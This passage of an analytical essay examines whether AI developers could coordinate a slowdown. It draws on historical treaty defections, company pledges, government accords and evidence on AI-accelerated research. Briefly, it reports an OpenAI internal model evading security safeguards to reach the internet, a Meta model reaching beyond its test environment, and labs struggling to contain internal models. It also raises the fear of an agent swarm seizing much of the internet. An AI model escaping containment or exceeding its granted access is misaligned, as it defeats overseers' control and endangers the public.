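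The response worked quickly. Members of the protocol reminded each other of their duty to report production and asked for more scientific advice, according to UNEP, the United Nations environment programme. The Chinese government cracked down on producers. By 2019, emissions from eastern China had fallen to about 5,000 tonnes a year, back to pre-2013 levels, according to *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals* (2021). NOAA (2021) found that the fall came soon enough to avoid a substantial delay in the ozone layer's recovery. Scientists never located the source of the remaining illegal emissions because there were too few monitoring stations.

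No country used the episode to justify bringing CFC-11 back. The violators saved some money on foam, but they did not put any other country at a serious disadvantage, and legal substitutes existed. They also seem to have acted against their own government's policy, and that government was able to shut them down.

### Gene-edited babies

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genomes he had edited as embryos to try to protect them from HIV. A third child was born later. Scientists around the world condemned him for ignoring a consensus that such work was premature. But Scientific American pointed out that there was no international moratorium on it at the time and no penalty for it in China. A commentary on the website of the Center for Genetics and Society doubted that a clear consensus had existed.

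He Jiankui had started recruiting couples in March 2017, so he hid the experiment from the wider world for about 20 months. He was punished more severely than any state in the other cases. A court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison for illegal medical practice, and he was banned from working on assisted reproduction and from applying for research funds, according to the Center for Genetics and Society.

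China then tightened its rules, prohibiting all clinical research on heritable genome editing in July 2024 (Wei 2024, *China bans clinical research in germline genome editing as ‘irresponsible’*). In 2025, three scientific and industry societies called for a ten-year international moratorium (Foong 2025, *Call for a 10-Year Moratorium on Heritable Human Genome Editing*).

Nobody had publicly confirmed another such birth by the end of 2025, but that is only weak evidence that the norm will last. Foong (2025) notes in *The Likely Future of Heritable Human Genome Editing* that He Jiankui is out of prison and has gone back to gene-editing research without state support. In 2025, at least two American start-ups said they would research embryo editing. If the technique becomes safer and parents will pay for it, others will have more to gain than He Jiankui did.

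### Which departures others copied

| Case | What the defector gained | Time until others knew | Punishment | Did others follow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naval limits | Freedom to build a larger fleet, partly wasted | None, as Japan gave two years' notice | None | Yes, though American rebuilding had begun earlier |
| Test moratorium | Better warheads and nearly eight months' lead in atmospheric tests | Almost none for the tests, months for the preparations | Condemnation | Yes, the United States within 15 days |
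| Biological weapons | Weapons and knowledge of doubtful military use | 4 years to the first strong suspicion, 14 to detailed evidence | Private diplomatic pressure | Not the United States |
| CFC-11 | Cheaper foam | 5 to 6 years | Chinese action against producers, none against China | No sign of it |
| Gene-edited babies | Brief fame | About 20 months | Three years in prison and professional bans | No confirmed births by the end of 2025 |

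When Japan and the Soviet Union openly resumed building or testing weapons that their rivals also wanted, the rivals followed. Each could reasonably argue that it had the right to resume. The two clear violations of treaties in force, which involved germ weapons and CFC-11, were secret and did not start a race.

Whether a rival follows a defector seems to depend more on how much the rival would lose by holding back than on how severely the defector is punished. The Soviet Union went almost entirely unpunished for its germ programme, and the United States still did not copy it. Kennedy believed that the United States would fall dangerously behind if it did not test, whereas Nixon based his decision on the belief that the United States could do without germ weapons whatever the Soviet Union did.

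Secrecy complicates this explanation, because a government cannot copy a programme it does not know about. If the United States had learned in 1975, when relations were worse than in 1989, that the Soviet programme was expanding, it might have reacted differently. Better inspection could therefore deter cheating, but if deterrence failed, it could also start the race sooner.

The five cases cannot settle such questions. Military value and openness went together in both cases where rivals followed, so their effects cannot be separated. Four features, each present or absent, can combine in 16 ways, and five cases cover at most five of them. All five are also known departures, which leaves out agreements that everybody kept and cheating that nobody found, so they cannot be used to estimate how often agreements fail. Both races also came during wider crises, one over Japanese expansion in Asia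 and the other over Berlin, which might have ended restraint anyway.

People have drawn opposite lessons from the naval treaties. The American naval historian Samuel Eliot Morison blamed them for leaving Guam and the Philippines defenceless. According to Dingman, many Japanese of the same generation thought their country had prospered under the treaty limits and might have avoided war by keeping to them.

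### How far AI resembles these cases

Governments already see advanced AI as a source of military power, like battleships and warheads. Unlike warheads, it also earns money, as foam made with CFC-11 did. Companies and governments could therefore each have reasons to leave an agreement, and a government that benefited from the cheating would be less eager to stop it than China was with CFC-11.

AI is much harder to detect than a battleship in a shipyard or an explosion in the atmosphere, and its data and algorithms are harder to track than nuclear material, as the Peace Research Center Prague notes. The closest match in this respect is the biological weapons programme that the Soviet Union hid partly in civilian institutes.

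The number of parties depends on what an agreement covers. Only a few companies, mostly in the United States and China, can build the most advanced models, about as many as there were naval powers in 1922. The many users of open-weight models are more like foam factories or fertility clinics, which are easier to control through national police and regulators than through a treaty.

AI differs from these earlier cases most in its speed. Two years' notice was useful to Japan's rivals because a battleship took longer than that to build, but several generations of AI models would appear in the same time. The ozone layer recovers over decades, so taking five or six years to find a violation was tolerable. A similar delay in AI could last longer than the period in which an agreement mattered.

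The nuclear test moratorium is probably the closest overall match for coordinated AI deployment. A few rivals stopped testing without inspections while their laboratories kept working, and the pause lasted almost three years before it ended within two weeks. The 1963 treaty then banned only the kinds of tests they could check, so testing continued underground. AI developers might similarly agree to limit public releases, which everyone can see, but not internal use. That would protect the public from some dangerous products, but the race to develop AI could continue, as the nuclear arms race did after the treaty.

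Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn reject such comparisons. In AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, they argue that AI is a general-purpose technology and too different from nuclear technology for the analogy to work. They think the analogy exaggerates how well governments could control the spread of models and draws attention away from AI's economic benefits. Their objection is stronger against plans to keep AI out of most countries' hands than against a pause among the few leading developers, which would not require anyone to give up existing AI.

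Others want to use the history more selectively. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear weapons. It acknowledges that critics often object that the two fields differ, but argues that the comparison can still help develop policy. *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* (2024), from the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, finds some parallels valuable and others irrelevant, and says the debate tends to draw on too narrow a range of examples.

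RWTH Aachen University's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* argues that most nuclear proliferation crises were disputes over where the line between peaceful and dangerous uses lay. Governments had to negotiate that line, and they adopted the controls they could agree on, which were not always the most reliable ones. The paper makes this argument in response to a common objection that nuclear technology has a clear line between peaceful and dangerous uses, while AI does not.

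## Attempts by AI companies and governments to slow down together

The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 rested on public statements, but they named a date and covered explosions that other countries could detect. AI companies have also publicly promised restraint, usually with conditions. A company may promise to hold back regardless of what others do, only if its rivals do the same, or once a law applies to everyone. A promise that depends on rivals or a law may never take effect, even if the company is sincere.

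In its charter of April 2018, OpenAI made an early promise to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before it did. OpenAI feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race without time for precautions. It suggested that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the other project succeeding within two years.

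A company that kept this promise would drop out of the race altogether, which is more than any leading lab offered in 2026. But OpenAI would decide for itself whether the rival shared its values, took enough care and was close enough to success. OpenAI would also have no obligation under the promise while it was ahead.

In May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Each promised to define the point at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that point. The promise did not depend on what rivals did, but each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether it has crossed them. The companies carry out the commitments through their safety policies, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since added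 provisions to theirs that take less careful rivals into account.

### Waiting for rivals

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, says it would probably be good to have more time before AI systems can build their own successors. Favaro and Clark expected Anthropic to slow down or pause temporarily if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too. The tools for checking would have to exist first, so that nobody could use a joint slowdown to secretly get ahead.

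A coordinated pause would require several well-funded labs in several countries to stop on the same terms, and each would need to confirm that the others had stopped. Somebody would also have to decide what starts a pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Favaro and Clark called the incentive to defect quietly "enormous", because whoever kept going could take the lead. They pointed out that governments have verified arms agreements, such as the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, but took decades to build the necessary equipment and trust.

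One lab could pause immediately, but in their view this would accomplish much less than a joint pause, because it would change which company was in front without giving society a way to deliberate about what came next. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* is also sceptical of a joint pause, which it describes as an extremely complex process of arms control.

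If every leading developer sincerely made Anthropic's promise, they could all keep racing without breaking it, as long as they had no way to verify what the others were doing. Even with verification, each would be waiting for the others to slow down. They would need a common starting date, which the nuclear powers had in 1958 but AI developers have not set.

On 30 November, OpenAI proposed a different kind of limit, on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that it was still imperative to keep building smarter AI, and they valued competition for driving progress and preventing a concentration of power. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they want the labs to agree on these limits and put safeguards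 in place before each increase in capability.

Developers could still race to a ceiling on capability, but they would gain less by hurrying, because whoever reached it first would have to wait for the others to catch up. The labs would have to agree on how to compare a model with people, which is difficult because models are already far better than people at some tasks and worse at others. A limit on the speed of development would avoid that comparison, but it would let developers continue indefinitely.

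### Waiting for a law

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive published the most detailed plan for a slowdown so far, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). Days earlier, a researcher, Jacob Coxon, had left the company, accusing both Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and the attack on Hugging Face worried him. He thought that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but no better aligned swarm of agents might be able to take over much of the internet.

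Amodei had seen little sense in slowing down in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He now thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent it on alignment. Under pacing, companies would keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had.

His plan had three parts:

- Each frontier company would give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee, much as some bank supervisors work inside banks. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
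- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- The United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they could verify compliance.

*Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026) reports that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wrote on social media that they agreed on the need for a slower pace. Agreeing to this did not require them to say how much they would slow down, when they would start, or what they would give up.

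Amodei warned that some useful forms of coordination between companies were "legally challenging" and would need government support. The main obstacle in the United States is antitrust law. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement between competitors to limit output is a textbook violation, and labs that jointly delayed their products could look much like a cartel.

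A safety motive might not protect AI companies from antitrust law if they agree to slow down. The National Society of Professional Engineers forbade its members to bid against each other on price, arguing that this would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court ruled against it in 1978, refusing to accept that competition itself was dangerous. Courts can also infer an agreement from public statements followed by matching conduct, so executives who take turns calling for a slowdown run some legal risk even if they sign nothing.

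Companies face less antitrust risk when they agree on technical standards, which courts often judge more leniently, or when they jointly lobby for a law. Congress could also exempt a pacing agreement from antitrust law. The legal risk helps explain why the labs have published many essays and appeals to government but have signed no contract with each other.

Antitrust law allows a company to decide independently to slow down. David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, challenged the companies to do so without waiting for the government. His challenge is a fair test of how much they would give up, but it doesn't solve the problem that Favaro and Clark described, because a company that accepted it would be vulnerable to every company that did not.

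Trump opposed new rules, and The Times of Israel reports that he blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns about AI. On 29 September he instead signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, and Brockman for OpenAI.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord calls for four layers of checks on frontier models. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use. An internal team should confirm that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator should test it independently, and a committee of independent directors should oversee the results. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and accepted that turning these measures into law might eventually make sense.

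Nothing in the accord limits the pace of development. A company could double its speed and still comply fully, provided its checks kept working. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility.

In his essay of 30 November, Amodei proposed a law based on risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. He wants a federal law to set minimum standards and let states go further in most areas, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). He still rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.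 He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

Lotz expects those who want restrictions to benefit when Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but a bill would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, had already compared the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, Tolkien's talking tree, who takes a whole day to say hello. A law that took two years to pass would miss much of the period it was meant to slow down.

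### What the companies did on their own

Anthropic went furthest in public. Nolan (2026) reported in September, in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, that it had given outside evaluators permanent access to its safety practices, and it has since begun working with them. It also postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which the model learns from an enormous body of data.

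Anthropic's pause in pretraining would last "at least six weeks", according to the passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He said the company wanted better alignment, and better protection against theft of the model, than it had at the time. More than 100 employees moved to safety work, according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026).

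Moving capability researchers to safety work may matter more than when training runs start. A company that only delays a run can use the time to prepare a better one and recover some of the lost progress. It can recover less if those researchers are working on safety during the delay.

Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. The wait is an experiment, and is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Anthropic proposes to require by law. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found the offer so inadequate that he was almost speechless. He had earlier compared Amodei's plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop. He now thought that slowing to 85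 would have been a more accurate comparison.

Häggström assumes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the most dangerous capabilities, which he considers optimistic. Six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days. Six waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to 12 to 18 months, which reaches the lower end of the extra year or two that Amodei wanted.

Even these totals are too high, because researchers keep working with the previous model during the wait. If the new model would make them twice as fast as the previous one, their work in those 14 days would have taken seven days with the new model, so the wait delays them by seven days. If it would make them four times as fast, the wait delays them by ten and a half days. A waiting period therefore does more when each model speeds up research a great deal, which is when a speed limit would be most useful, but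 a 14-day wait does little in either case.

Anthropic has also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Eadicicco. Neither that pause nor the delay in pretraining stops its researchers from using existing models. Only the 14-day rule directly limits the use of a new model in building its successors.

OpenAI had also delayed training in September. According to Lotz, it did so after an internal model got around its security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. Amodei stressed that no incident had prompted Anthropic's delay. A company that stops after an accident may only be fixing a fault, so Anthropic's delay is somewhat better evidence of willingness to slow down. OpenAI still lost time by delaying, and both companies have acknowledged that such delays weaken their competitive position.

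OpenAI continued other parts of its business. On the day of the White House accord, it launched a range of products meant to make AI more persistent and independent, including a personal assistant. Basu reports that Altman postponed OpenAI's initial public offering until the company could "make confident safety decisions", while it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

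None of the other endorsers seems to have announced a delay like Anthropic's. Musk's SpaceX was increasing its spending on AI when he called for a slower pace, according to Isaac. Google and Meta signed the accord. Meta had also disclosed a test in which a model reached beyond its test environment, but in October it launched Muse Wonder, its most capable family of models. No Chinese developer signed the accord. China dismissed the American appeals as a Cold War tactic, so its companies had little reason to treat them as an offer.

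### Models that stay inside the company

These claims are harder to judge because companies' internal models differ from their public ones. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI have models far more powerful than their public ones, and have struggled to contain or control them in internal tests. Many employees no longer believe their companies can safely release the strongest ones. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want training to stop. Employees are also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

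A model can be valuable to its developer before the public has heard of it. In March 2026, a month before disclosing Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked 130 employees in its research teams how much the model helped them. The median respondent reported producing about four times as much as they would have without any AI. Anthropic thought the true gain was somewhat lower, because people tend to overestimate such effects.

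A pause in releases could even speed up the race to develop AI, if companies moved chips from serving customers to research. Outside researchers would also be testing models that fell further and further behind the companies' internal ones.

Outsiders can see a product launch and estimate the size of a data centre, but they cannot see whether a new model helped to design an experiment on the thirteenth day or the fifteenth, or how a company separates capability research from other work. Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, for example, and a tool that makes training more reliable could serve safety and capabilities teams equally well.

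The companies' own reports only partly fill this gap. Amodei conceded in September that although Anthropic's reports are hundreds of pages long, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, reads this as an admission that a long report may be incomplete.

Embedded evaluators could do better, because they would have access to training processes as well as finished models. How much they would support an agreement depends on whom they could tell about violations. A rival deciding whether to keep holding back needs to hear about a violation promptly, so it gains little from an evaluator who can report only to the board of the company being evaluated.

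### What governments agreed

On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. The call sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

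The United States and China talked about accidents and human control more than about the speed of AI development. After a Chinese state visit in September, the White House announced a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei applauded. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) describes the presidents' November meeting in Shenzhen. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details. In its account, China called for keeping AI "always under human control".

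A hotline could keep either country from mistaking an accident for an attack, and regular talks could build the habits that an arms agreement needs. Neither measure would require developers in the two countries to slow their training.

### Whether there is an agreement to break

| Promise or proposal | When it applies | What it would restrain |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter, 2018 | A careful rival is close to AGI | Competing with that rival |
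| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Risks pass a threshold the company has set | Developing or deploying the model |
| Anthropic's June statement | Other frontier developers verifiably slow down | Development |
| White House accord | Already | Unchecked training and use, at any speed |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Already, as an experiment | Using a new model for capability research |
| OpenAI's November proposal | The labs agree | How capable AI becomes |
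| Amodei's proposed law | Congress passes it | The speed of development, among other things |

Meta could double the pace of its training without breaking the accord, and it never signed the Paris Call. Musk endorsed a slower pace, so he could break his word by speeding up. But nobody could show that he had done so, because he never specified a pace.

Anthropic's promise is specific enough to break. If it used a new model for capability research on the tenth day, it would gain a few days at most. No rival has promised to wait as well, so Anthropic would not be exploiting anyone else's restraint, and a rival that used Anthropic's six-week delay to get ahead would not be defecting.

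There is no agreement on pace yet for anyone to defect from. The companies share the view that development is going too fast, and they have tried some separate experiments to address it. In December OpenAI and Anthropic each published measures of AI progress, which they could one day use to decide when to slow down. They did not set a shared threshold at which both would have to act.

Public endorsements and a costly delay could still help if the race is a stag hunt, because they are evidence that the others want to cooperate, but they would change little if the race is a prisoner's dilemma.

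### Sincerity and self-interest

Anthropic and OpenAI have both accepted delays that set them back against close rivals. Anthropic moved staff off work that makes its products more capable, and gave outsiders access before anyone required it to. Amodei's preference for a federal minimum also counts in his favour, since a company that wanted only to limit its own burden would probably ask Congress to bar states from adding stricter rules. Commercial strategy also doesn't easily explain why employees have resigned or signed public statements.

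There is also a good case that the plan suits Amodei's own interests. Lotz describes Anthropic as at the forefront of AI development, and limiting the pace of development would help a leading company keep its position. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would provide time without sacrificing commercial advantage or the American lead. He also wants to keep export controls on China while seeking its cooperation. To a Chinese official, that could look like a request to slow down from someone who also wants to keep China at a disadvantage.

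In its leaked prospectus, Anthropic set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Basu. A reputation for caution is worth money to a company that has to tell investors both things. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. If Amodei is wrong, even a sincere effort to pace development could be far too little.

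The two motives are difficult to separate because either could lead a company that is ahead to act in much the same way. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a leader can have good reason to pause where a laggard would race, simply because the leader will probably win anyway. A worried leader would delay as Anthropic did, but a shrewd one might too. The evidence of worry would be much stronger if Anthropic fell behind and still waited.

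## Whether the first to break away wins outright

How much a company risks by waiting depends on what a rival could do with the lead it gained. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered whether one project might gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". He argued that this depends largely on how long AI takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it, compared with the gap between the leading projects. If the transition takes weeks and the nearest rival is months behind, the leader finishes before the rival begins, but several projects will probably go through the transition at the same time if it takes decades.

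A leader also has to be able and willing to use its advantage. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, but it had few at first and did not want another major war, and the Soviet Union built its own.

### What a three-month lead is worth

Suppose two equally advanced developers agree to pause. One secretly keeps developing, and the other takes three months to notice and start again. If they then work in the same way and neither copies the other, the developer that paused stays three months behind. How much of a disadvantage that is depends on how AI capabilities grow.

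AI capabilities may double at a steady rate. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that this length doubles about every 3.6 months on mostly software tasks. At that rate, a developer with a six-week lead would have a model that can complete tasks about 1.3 times as long as its rival's, and a three-month lead would raise that to about 1.8 times. The best public models manage tasks of up to 27 hours, so a developer three months behind would have a model that manages about 15 hours.

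A lead in the length of tasks a model can complete does not translate directly into a lead in power. The leader's model may be able to carry out a cyberattack that takes 20 hours of skilled work when the follower's cannot, but both can probably carry out one that takes 10 hours. Most of the tasks used to measure this also have answers that a computer can check. When METR instead asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A developer's power also depends on how many copies of a model it can run, and on money, factories and armies, none of which double every 3.6 months as task length does.

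Progress could instead speed up as AI takes over more of the research. Let the leader's capability after *t* months be 1/(12 − *t*), on an arbitrary scale. It doubles in the first six months, again in the next three, and again in the six weeks after that. The follower is three months behind, so its capability is 1/(15 − *t*).

| Month | Leader | Follower | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 1.25 |
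| 6 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 2 |
| 11 | 1 | 0.25 | 4 |
| 11.9 | 10 | 0.32 | 31 |

The follower stays three months behind, but the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's keeps growing. Catching the cheater sooner delays this only slightly. With a lead of only six weeks, the leader would still reach four times the follower's capability at month 11.5, two weeks later than with a three-month lead.

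The formula gives infinite capability at month 12, which is impossible, so suppose that progress stops at a capability of 10. The leader reaches that level at month 11.9, and the follower catches up at month 14.9. From month 11 until about month 14.6, the leader is at least four times as capable as the follower. It wins outright only if it uses that time to do something the follower cannot undo.

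### Whether progress is speeding up

The best evidence comes from Anthropic, which let METR study its internal data and interview its staff in the autumn of 2026. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, and had made as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the previous two. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR ruled out growth in training compute as the cause. METR's researchers thought AI itself was responsible for much of the speed-up, and found no shortage of computing power or data holding Anthropic back.

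Outsiders cannot fully check this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that its assessors found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR also warned that the speed-up might apply only to well-specified tasks and that Anthropic might have understated its earlier progress.

METR would not be surprised if the true pace of progress were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the old one, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate from this that AI has made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even their model's most aggressive forecast had given this speedup less than a 4 percent chance of happening by November. They now all expect that in 2027, unless developers deliberately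 slow down, an AI company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones.

Doubling the overall pace of AI progress takes much more than twice the research labour, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study. Capability depends on both training compute and algorithms. If each contributed half of past growth and compute keeps growing at the same rate, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If experiments and labour matter equally, tripling the pace with the same chips takes nine times the labour. Sustaining that pace takes even more, because good ideas get harder to find. Cotra's very uncertain guess is that Anthropic's researchers now work about 10 times as fast as they would without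 AI. Employees informally put it at about 12.

The amount of code AI companies produce does not settle whether the first to break away would win outright. In July, METR (2026) calculated that an eightfold rise in code output at Anthropic could reflect coding that was at least 23 times as fast, if extra code was worth little, or a much smaller speedup, if extra code was worth a lot.

Even if the pace has doubled, the accelerating example may not be the right one, because the pace could have jumped once and then levelled off into steady doubling at a higher speed. For acceleration to continue, each improvement in AI has to speed up research enough to more than offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

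In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson, who studies the economics of advanced AI, takes METR's findings as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating. He notes that Anthropic roughly doubled its pace without running short of computing power for experiments, which is evidence against economists' predictions that computing power would tightly limit progress from the start. It could still become a limit later, and developers may discover some new algorithms only when they can train larger models.

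The speed-up may also be uneven. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where models are easier to train because a computer can check their answers. If AI stays much weaker at choosing what to research, human judgment could limit the pace of progress. On balance, the evidence from 2026 favours faster progress over the old steady pace, but one year is too little evidence to tell whether the pace will double again.

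### How far apart the developers are

Amodei says American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and the order changes. Since 2024, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each ranged from slightly ahead of the industry's trend to about half a year behind it.

Public models can hide the real gap between developers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic's acceleration is clear only when its unreleased models are included. A developer may also be slow to recognise what its own models can do. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

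The AI gap between the United States and China depends heavily on what one measures. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence finding that Chinese models were only 6 percent behind in June 2026, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. But in July, Shen (2026) reported in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 32.2 percent in British and American tests of cyberattack ability, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent. For a country worried about its security, the cyber gap probably matters more than the overall gap.

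The lag between open-weight models and the best closed models roughly shows how long a lead lasts before anyone with enough chips can have the same capability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the average lag at about three months in October 2025 and four months in the first part of 2026. In cyber capabilities, the lag was six to seven months in October 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute had earlier put it at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

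Individual models vary in how long they take to catch up. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* cites an index by which Kimi K3.1 Pro took 93 days to reach the level of a closed American model. Amazon's open-weight Ergo took 177 days to match Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

At METR's doubling rate, a four-month lead means being able to automate tasks about 2.2 times as long, and a seven-month lead almost 4 times as long. Such leads are valuable to a company selling software, but on their own they are far from enough to dominate a great power.

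### What closes a lead

A rival can learn a lot just from seeing that something works. When OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, it included a graph showing the model did better when it used more computing power to answer. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Davidson argues that this announcement alone made similar systems much easier to build. DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 about four months after the announcement.

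Developers can also train a model on the answers of a more capable one, a technique called distillation. This needs only access to the other company's product, so a company that sells its best model also helps its rivals catch up. OpenAI and Anthropic have been making distillation harder. The Chinese company Z.AI delayed its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, which had been planned for November 2026, partly because of better safeguards against distillation, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The article relies on anonymous sources, but it suggests that imitation has been saving Chinese developers a good deal of time.

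A rival could close the gap at once by stealing the leader's model. Lifland and colleagues think that if American companies soon train AI that can replace their researchers, China will probably be able to steal the training method, and perhaps the model itself. Stealing the model would give China the leader's ability to automate research as well as its product.

People carry knowledge between companies too. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and researchers who change jobs know which expensive experiments failed, even if they take no documents. Less could leak this way if AI does most of the research, because fewer people would know the important secrets.

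### What widens a lead

Computing power becomes more important as AI takes over research. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally. On that assumption, a follower with a quarter of the leader's chips but just as many human researchers would improve its algorithms half as fast. If AI did all the research, a quarter of the chips would also mean a quarter of the labour, and the follower would improve a quarter as fast. Stealing the leader's model would not solve this problem, because the follower could run only as many copies as its chips allowed.

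This is the reasoning behind American export controls. The United States bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies have been renting them in other countries. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) describes a rule from November that requires overseas data centres serving Chinese companies to identify their end users. The rule also adds licensing requirements for chip sales to five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore.

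Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, the Business Times reports. A model that is four months behind the frontier when it comes out will be about 10 months behind by the time its successor arrives six months later, or about 16 months behind if the successor takes a year.

Chinese developers are adapting, however. In late November Z.AI released GLM-5.4, built on a model with 750 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with two to three trillion. If so, a chip shortage is partly pushing Chinese companies towards more efficient methods, which would still help if they later got more chips.

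Secrecy can protect a lead for a while. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". A company could go further by keeping its best models for internal use, which would stop rivals from distilling them. But it would then need investors or a government to replace the lost revenue that pays for chips.

### Whether a lead could become economic dominance

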